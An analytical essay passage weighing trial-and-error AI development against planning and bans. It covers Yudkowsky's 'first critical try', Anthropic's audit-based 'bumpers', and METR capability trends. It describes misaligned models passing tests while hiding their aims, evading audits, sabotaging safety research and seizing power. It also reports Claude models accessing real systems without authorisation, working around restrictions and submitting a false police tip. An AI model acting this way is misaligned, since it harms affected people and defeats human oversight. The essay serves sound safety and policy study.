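Nobody can make an estimate for AI like the one for carbon dioxide, because nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before its mistakes became irreversible. AI is also advancing much faster than the climate is warming. AI companies mostly work by trial and error. They train a model, look for faults, retrain it, release it and correct the faults that appear in use.

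The dispute about this practice centres on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. When a chatbot's aims are slightly wrong, it gives bad answers until the company retrains it. A system much more capable than people might stop anyone from retraining it. Researchers use the term "first critical try" for the first time people could be unable to recover from such a failure.

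### Safe tests and real conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that the world usually muddles through. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the development of AI into two periods, Before and After, separated by the point at which at least one system could kill everybody if it tried. Until that point, people survive their mistakes and can study them. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but everyone's life depends on those methods working in the second.

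In 2026 Yudkowsky defended this argument with examples from spaceflight. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so engineers could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI company may plan to retrain or shut down a faulty system, but the plan fails if the fault leads the system to resist.

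The Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but its tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in space. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are much worse prepared, because they understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA's engineers understood valves and fuel.

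An AI system with bad aims might behave well for as long as it was too weak to succeed, a difficulty that valves don't pose. Lending someone ten dollars is similarly a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief would return the ten.

Suppose that researchers think a new system has a 20 percent chance of having aims that would lead it to seize power if it could. They run 30 tests, and a system with such aims would have a 10 percent chance of misbehaving in each one. If the system passes them all, the chance that it has such aims falls to about 1 percent. But if half of the systems with such aims would recognise the tests and behave well, passing all 30 lowers the chance only to about 12 percent, and further tests could not bring it below 11 percent.

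Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, which France spent years building against a German invasion. France fell in 1940 after German troops came through the Ardennes forest, and it had no chance to improve the defences and try again. One reply is that Germany had also staked a great deal on one plan. An AI system that tried to seize power might likewise get only one chance, and if it tried too early, people would learn a lot from its failure. This is a good reply for systems that misjudge their own strength, but it is less reassuring about systems that are better than people at judging when they can win.

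### What people can learn before the critical try

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, complained that Yudkowsky often blurs two claims. One is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected developers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some practice.

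Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. His essay, which Christiano was answering, had already said that people could gather information from systems too weak to be fatal. Both men expect developers to learn something, but they disagree about whether it will be enough. Nobody yet has a good way to measure how much of what works on a weak system will still work on a much stronger one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that having a single try is not alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would get no second try if it contained a deadly poison, but the chance of that is tiny. People have also done difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in similar but safer conditions. The worry about AI is that no safe conditions may be similar enough to the dangerous ones.

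Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a first critical try. One arises only if AI systems could overpower humanity by choosing to, and he distinguishes four ways they might gain that power.

| How AI systems could overpower humanity | Prospects for preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One system could do it alone | Plausible, if everyone else stays strong enough to resist any single system |
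| Several could do it by coordinating | Harder, because people may need powerful AI systems to defend against other ones |
| Many could do it by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them would not help |
| Many could do it by seeking power separately over a long period | Easier than the previous case, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

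In the last case, society can still learn by trial and error. The third case is awkward because a war or a natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once, and one visible rebellion might set off others. Like Morone and Woodhouse, Carlsmith wants to change the conditions so that no single failure is fatal. But his advice depends on no developer getting far ahead of the rest. Society would also still have to pass the next critical try after passing one, and with a stronger system.

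### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the most explicit plan for aligning AI by trial and error. It compares its safeguards to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, but expects that "we can still muddle through without this kind of deep understanding".

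Under this plan, developers train a model and then audit it in several ways at once, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into behaving badly. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Anthropic, for example, found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training. Once a model passes, developers release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

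The essay predicts that half a dozen audits, none of them reliable alone, would together catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability. The main weakness it identifies is that a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes might end up selecting one that evades the audits.

A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Let *g* be the chance that a round of training produces a well-aligned model, which always passes, and *e* the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If the developer repeats the loop until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

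(1 − *g*)*e* ÷ [*g* + (1 − *g*)*e*].

Six independent audits that each miss 30 percent of misaligned models would together miss 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 percent. But if one misaligned model in twenty can evade all six, the combined miss rate, *e*, is about 5 percent.

| | Six independent audits (*e* = 0.07%) | One misaligned model in 20 evades them all (*e* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Half of training rounds succeed** | 0.07% | 5% |
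| **One round in ten succeeds** | 0.7% | 31% |

When training usually fails and the audits all miss the same problems, nearly a third of the models that pass are misaligned. So if many attempts fail before one passes, that is a reason to distrust the one that passed.

*Putting up Bumpers* recommends that researchers test the audits by deliberately building a misaligned model and trying to get it past them. It limits its claims to systems of about human ability, because much stronger ones might evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of. The hope is that developers will have trustworthy AI systems to do much of the safety research by the time those stronger systems arrive. The plan depends on those first research systems being aligned, since misaligned ones could sabotage the work on their successors.

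Yudkowsky and the Anthropic essay describe researchers' understanding of AI similarly but reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky compares alignment research to alchemy, which had many recipes and little theory. The Anthropic essay expects researchers' understanding to look "more like today's ML [machine learning] engineering than today's aerospace engineering." Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build advanced AI with present methods. The Anthropic essay assumes that competition will lead companies to build it anyway, and looks for the best protections possible in the time available.

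### How much time slow adoption leaves

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have longer to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but only as fast as people and organisations learned to use them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. If AI spreads similarly, its early users will discover many of its faults before the rest of society depends on it.

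This often happens in medicine. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a program many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed it. The program was disappointing, but doctors were still examining the patients.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years, so someone has to work out how to speed them up without making them less safe. They want alignment to be one of many defences and regard resilience as the most neglected. Wildavsky would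 have approved, though they place more weight than he did on reforming public institutions.

Kapoor and colleagues are right that a model's test score does little to predict when a hospital will use it. Their argument is weaker inside AI companies, because a developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does not protect against a failure that begins inside the company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

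### Whether a gentle transition would last

Even a slow and well-managed transition to advanced AI might not keep most people alive. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that AI develops gradually, that the first superhuman systems are fairly kind, that experiments on weaker systems are informative and that defences stop early attempts to seize power. It still predicts that most ordinary humans would die or die out within about ten to eighty years, unless somebody had built lasting safeguards.

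The reasoning is evolutionary. Anyone with enough computing power could copy and modify digital minds. Some lineages would gather as many resources as possible, and their descendants would tend to do the same. Other minds could tolerate this while the solar system's resources were plentiful, but once they ran short, the greedier lineages would crowd out everyone else, including people. This could happen fast, because digital minds might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in one year. Kinder systems would therefore have to agree on rules early, while they were still strong enough to enforce them.

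The essay presents this as a moderately confident guess. One weak point is that greed wins only if the greedy can take what others hold. If defence is much easier than attack, a peaceful group could keep its territory indefinitely without expanding. But the argument exposes a gap in the case for small steps. That case usually covers the first few years of a new technology and assumes that later generations will be as able to correct mistakes as the present one.

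A reader who identified with the "muddle through" camp replied in the comments that somebody watching an early steam engine in 1712 might have imagined steam-powered mills and ships, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. The reader argued that a detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed and probably made things worse. The reader also feared that any power strong enough to provide permanent safeguards would belong to cruel people whom nobody could remove, and supported muddling through "only because I see no alternative".

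The essay's author agreed that nobody could have reasoned their way safely through the industrial revolution, and admitted having no plan for building lasting safeguards without some muddling through. But an observer in 1712 could have seen that the steam engine would change almost everything, and could have ruled out some courses of action. By the end of the exchange, the two were close to Etzioni's position that small steps need a sense of direction. They still disagreed about whether anyone can see far enough ahead to provide that direction.

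### How fast AI was advancing in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

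Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time matters more for judging how long a warning leaves to act, because at the present pace a 2.3-fold error in the horizon changes the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

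AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises what METR concluded after examining progress at Anthropic in October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

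Progress is slower where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on problems that a computer can mark. In a test by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

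Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with figures from AI companies about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, they would reach today's benchmark figures in about 18 months. Naam's more important finding is that, between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. If that continues, people will have considerably more time than METR's trend implies.

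Much depends on which abilities are dangerous. Running a company or a war takes judgement, and models still lack a good deal of it. They improve fastest on tasks where they can check whether an attempt worked, and breaking into a computer is closer to that kind of task.

### Failures in testing and how long they went unnoticed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Five days later, AISI reported an incident in a hacking exercise for which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment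 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These failures were survivable but serious enough to prompt changes, as trial and error requires. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident.

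In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, some on American government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

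Detection was much less impressive. Anthropic found the three July incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some of the tests that had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as severe. No team of people could have read so much, but this method relies on one Claude model to recognise another's misconduct.

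In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Fortune story *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam, but two months is a substantial part of the time AI abilities take to double.

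| Delay | Length | Growth in METR's time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|
| From the January incident to its discovery | About 7 months | Almost fourfold |
| From the false police tip to its disclosure | About 2 months | About 1.5 times |
| From AISI's incident report to the resumption of most tests | About 2 months | About 1.5 times |

By the time Anthropic learned of the January incident, the best models could handle tasks almost four times as long as when it happened. The company could still correct its procedures because the lesson about internet access also applied to newer models, though a lesson about how one model reasons might have been out of date.

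Anthropic already knew about some of the causes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in the reports it publishes with new models, but kept releasing models without eliminating them. That may have been reasonable given how useful the models were and how little harm had resulted.

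*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) warns that developers could go on making that judgement until it is too late. In its scenario, AI systems regularly misbehave, people catch most of the failures, and no single failure is bad enough to justify a drastic response. At each stage the benefits of the current systems outweigh the harms, so companies keep using them while they build stronger ones. People get plenty of feedback about the present systems, but the danger comes from their successors.

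Feedback may also become scarcer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Evidence that would count against each side

Christiano and Anthropic can fairly claim that bad behaviour has appeared in systems too weak to do irreparable damage, and that developers changed their practices because of it. Their case would suffer if a model passed every audit and its developer later discovered that it had been misaligned all along, or if researchers who build misaligned models on purpose could regularly get them past the audits. If those researchers failed, that would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because there are many kinds of misaligned model that nobody has thought to build.

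Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the incidents came to light late and partly by luck, and that the models involved made no known effort to hide what they had done. Their position is harder to test, because no experiment that people are sure to survive can fully reproduce the conditions they fear. Still, before training a stronger model, researchers could write down how they expect its aims to go wrong and which corrections they expect to work. If their predictions were right for several generations in a row, including one with a large jump in ability, the claim that weak systems teach too little about strong ones would be much less plausible. A single model that behaved better than expected, or a few years without incidents, would be weaker evidence against that claim.

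The gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues. Their view would be weaker if AI agents began to produce research that expert reviewers accepted, or if the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own work started to double every few months. A serious accident inside an AI company, caused by a model that customers had not yet adopted, would weaken it more, because slow adoption would not have prevented the accident.

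Most of this evidence would appear first inside a few companies, and outsiders may not see it. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other companies develop AI faster.

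## Whether plans and bans do better

AI developers who rely on trial and error may learn too slowly, but that doesn't prove that anything else would work better. A government can stop a technology that would have saved lives, or give itself powers that nobody can later take away.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compared invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

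His main example is an imagined history of nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist who discovered this could ask colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have to tell them the secret to persuade them. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would start guessing why. After a few cities had burned, it might try to confiscate every battery and pane of glass.

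Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He claimed that nobody could reasonably be confident the hypothesis was false, but not that it was true.

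Some black balls, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, would call for global governance. A weapon that anyone could make would call for extremely effective policing. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among 8 billion people, that is at least 8,000 attackers. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, at least 80 cities would still be destroyed.

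To show what better policing might involve, he described a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would scan the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. It would take many years to build, and the warning might come only days before the first attack, so governments would have to build it before anyone discovered the weapon. He suggested they could leave it mostly unused until then, but admitted that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism".

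### Protections that could become permanent

Bostrom himself stated the main objection, which is that a world government captured by a harmful ideology could mean "game over for political progress", because its rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. People under a bad government today can at least see how other countries are governed, and some can leave.

Suppose that the chance of drawing a black ball this century is 10 percent, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent nine in ten of the resulting disasters. It would lower the risk by 9 percentage points. But if the system also had a 1 percent chance each decade of falling to a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of this over the century would be

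1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent.

The protection would then be slightly more dangerous than going without it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small, repeated risk of capture can cancel a large benefit. The case for protection is even weaker if the black ball would cause only devastation as Bostrom defined it, because a civilisation that loses 15 percent of its people can recover.

Bostrom replied that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. The second reply is reasonable, but the first works only as long as those bodies stay independent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects worldwide surveillance even assuming that black balls exist.

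His more modest suggestions are easier to defend. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, and certain laboratories could check their employees' backgrounds. A government can try such measures one at a time and drop those that fail, though each protects against only a few dangers.

### How caution nearly stopped nuclear power

The United States never banned nuclear power. Regulators added precautions one by one, often after something had gone wrong. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and regulators then required plants to protect the cables of their safety systems. After Three Mile Island, they issued no new operating licences for about a year. They also demanded better instruments, more training for operators and evacuation plans for people nearby. They applied many new rules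 to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work.

According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, nuclear plants that opened in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Construction costs, excluding interest, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000 in constant dollars. Reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, which Pielke attributes to rebuilding rather than financing. In May 2025 the president ordered regulators to set clearer limits on changes during construction, but a later president could reverse the order.

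People disagree about how much of this was the regulators' fault. Ted Nordhaus, who helped compile the cost figures, blames the regulators in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He finds it strange that many progressive supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation made it much more expensive, while opponents of nuclear power say that it did. Others point to France, where a state-owned company built many reactors to a few standard designs and costs rose much less. The Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation, blames a mixture of heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement for the costs of more recent projects in the United States, France and Finland.

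The timing also suggests several causes. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so demand had collapsed before Three Mile Island. Electricity use was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. But regulation had also been raising costs before the accident, partly because containment could no longer be guaranteed for larger reactors. In 2011, Davis found in *Prospects for Nuclear Power* that high construction costs made new plants hard to justify economically, even before counting the risk of accidents.

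Whatever the cause, utilities burned more coal and gas instead. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. They give no source, but a rough calculation can test the figure. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated that European power stations caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour from coal, 2.8 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear. A large reactor generates about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so a hundred more would have generated 21,000 terawatt-hours over thirty years.

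| If the extra reactors had replaced | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| Only coal | About 510,000 |
| Half coal and half gas | About 290,000 |
| Only gas | About 57,000 |

Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, so the scale is realistic. But because demand was so weak, they would have abandoned some of those projects under any rules. If regulation was responsible for half of the missing reactors, the first figure falls to about 255,000. "Hundreds of thousands" is therefore plausible if the reactors would mainly have replaced coal and regulation was a major reason utilities didn't build them.

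Even the lowest figure is many times the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that experts expected from Chernobyl. This is good evidence for Wildavsky's warning that preventing one danger can leave people exposed to an older one. It is weaker evidence against caution about AI or engineered viruses, because even a very bad reactor accident would leave most of the country unharmed.

This result is also awkward for incrementalists, because no grand plan produced it. Regulators reacted to one problem at a time, as Lindblom recommended, and their job was to make reactors safe, not to count deaths from coal. The country also couldn't quickly reverse course. Two new reactors in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because American companies were out of practice at building them.

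### A detailed plan for AI

Three proposals from 2026 are meant to avoid both acting too late on AI and restricting it too much. One is a detailed plan for the next fourteen years. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to learn a great deal now and regulate heavily only if they need to. Watney, who runs the public policy team at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, wants adaptable institutions and a supply of laws drafted before the next crisis.

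| | What it asks for now | What it leaves open | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Limits on computing power for AI research; tracking of AI chips; devices for inspecting data centres | How researchers will solve alignment | The agreement collapses, or regulators approve a dangerous system |
| **Radical Optionality** | Reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, expert staff and better security at AI companies | When to regulate heavily, and how | The government sees the danger but can't act in time |
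| **Watney's proposal** | Independent auditors, accident investigators and draft laws | Which laws to pass | A crisis comes too soon, or politicians choose a worse draft |

The plan comes from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040*, who call it Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that distrust each other might do this:

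1. They use sales records and inspections to find the world's AI chips, nearly all of which come from a few factories.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can monitor.
3. They raise the permitted level of AI ability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
4. They put huge numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment, under heavy guard, and go further only if that work succeeds.

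The main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, defended the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). When the host asked why people can't just muddle through, Kokotajlo replied that "of course we're probably going to muddle through", but that their chance of success depends on how well they have prepared.

He also wants to limit the damage if the agreement fails. Factories would keep making chips during a slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, the race would resume with far more computing power. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its centres in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. This could be as hard to negotiate as the slowdown itself, but it is an unusually serious attempt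 to deal with the problem.

Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he cites a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. By these figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is 4 to 17 percent. He thinks it would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI system that they believed was safe, probably in the first few years. His team has also played out such agreements as a game. About twice, as he recalls, governments limited computing power without looking at what companies used it for. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, so they made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over.

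Hidden chips are another weakness. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and estimate that a country would need more than a decade to build a decisive AI system with the rest. That estimate depends on how fast AI methods improve. If better methods doubled each chip's output every year, the hidden 1.5 percent could do as much after about six years as all the chips could at the start. The plan would make this easier by requiring AI projects to publish their research, which a cheating country could read too.

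*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and restricted dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. Regulators would not have to judge, year after year, how much more capable AI systems could safely become. But researchers would have to solve alignment without the help of expert-level AI, which could take decades. Kokotajlo says he would lean towards a shutdown if he thought agreements could last that long. Astral Codex Ten casts doubt on this, noting that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

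A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that letting two governments monitor all AI computing would be at least as frightening as superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that each country would regulate its own companies and that customers' use of AI would stay private. These limits would make the proposal much less intrusive than Bostrom's neck tags, but it would still give governments detailed knowledge of the most powerful technology in the world.

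### Preparing without deciding

Winter and Bullock distrust plans because governments have been so bad at predicting technology. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have needed to pass another to correct the figure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster.

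They want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation but impose very little cost on companies. They argue from option value that if AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with only a 5 percent chance of helping is still worth paying for.

But an option helps little if nobody uses it in time. Winter and Bullock don't ask for wider emergency powers, because a government could turn them against its critics. They think the US government is already abusing such powers in a dispute with Anthropic. Their concern is reasonable, but they admit that the executive would have to act quickly in the classic catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping control. An agency might know exactly which model was dangerous and still have to wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023.

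Bullock (2026) concedes the opposite danger, that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. He and Winter rely on elected politicians to restrain it. That may be enough for reporting rules, which do little harm if the agency is overzealous.

Watney agrees with much of this and is more concerned with the politics. He points out that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers mostly wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now advise against this, because a model can learn from the same papers how to evade its safeguards. If a law had required such training, it would now be doing harm.

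He would rather pay for institutions that can notice such changes. He wants a body like the one that investigates American plane crashes, and a laboratory that spends heavily to find out what the strongest models can do before criminals do. He suggests giving two or three organisations the same task, so that one can succeed if another fails. The US government's AI testing centre would need about $84 million a year, a very small sum for the government. Like von Neumann, he doubts that anyone can design all the right institutions in advance. Almost everyone wants wise and capable institutions, but he gives little guidance on what they should do when their experts disagree.

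### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Watney wants laws drafted early because he expects Congress to do little about AI for long periods and then a great deal at once. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), taking the name from a theory that species evolve in the same pattern.

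In their account, a small circle of officials, companies and experts usually controls a policy area and makes minor adjustments while few others pay attention. Then an accident or a campaign changes how the public sees the issue. New committees, courts and agencies get involved, the old circle loses control, and policy changes greatly within a few years. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. Americans associated it with progress in the 1950s, but many later saw it as a threat.

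They and other colleagues also studied yearly changes in US federal spending. If many small, independent influences determined each change, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers found more tiny changes and more enormous ones than a bell curve would have, and fewer medium-sized ones. Budgets had been some of the best evidence for Lindblom's description of government, and in most years they do fit it.

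They think the reason is that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. Suppose a growing danger requires a limit to become 2 percentage points stricter every year, but legislators act only when it is 20 points too loose. They do nothing for nine years and then tighten it by 20 points in the tenth. The average change is a small step of 2 points a year, but for most of the decade the limit is much looser than people need.

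This is a problem for incrementalists, who rely on each step to correct the last one soon. It also means that when change comes, it can be large and hurried, as with Sri Lanka's sudden ban on farm chemicals in 2021 and the crisis laws that Romano criticised.

Planners have a different difficulty, because they can't choose when the opportunity comes. Watney cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which led the United States to create NASA and its defence research agency within a year. He also cites the security laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of which remain controversial. A crisis can get a prepared proposal passed quickly whether or not it is good. Plan A would also need governments to keep their commitments for a decade after public attention had moved on.

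Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains past sudden policy changes better than it predicts the next one. Preparing a good draft bill in advance takes little effort and could help if a crisis comes, but nobody can count on a crisis coming early enough and leading legislators to choose the right draft.

### Commitments that can't wait

The proposals for what the US government should do next year overlap a good deal. All of them include employing people who can test advanced AI. Kokotajlo also wants to protect whistleblowers, as do Winter and Bullock. These measures are cheap and easy to undo. The proposals differ on commitments that take longer to carry out or that restrict AI companies before anyone has proof of danger.

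People have to prepare a response in advance if it will take longer than the time left after a warning. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to build monitored data centres would take 6 to 18 months. If a danger doubles every four months and the warning comes at a quarter of the irreversible level, governments have eight months to act and could finish as much as ten months late. Developing the monitoring equipment beforehand would cost a few billion dollars by his estimate, and installing it would add 1 percent or less to the price of each new data centre. If the danger never appeared, most of that money would be wasted, but governments could switch the equipment off.

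Legislators can also settle some decisions beforehand. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Congress could decide now, for example, that a company must stop training a model if tests show that the model can copy itself to outside computers. Such a rule places little burden on companies unless the condition is met, in which case it saves months of argument.

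But it works only if the evidence appears in time. Like Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo fears that a misaligned system would hide its aims during tests, in which case the condition would never be met. If he is right, governments have to slow AI development before they have proof. Winter and Bullock think that it is too early for such limits and that research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway.

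Kokotajlo has partly revised his own plan because time is short. He thinks AI is as likely as not to have taken over all AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the agreement in his scenario begins. He now wants the United States to restrict its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.
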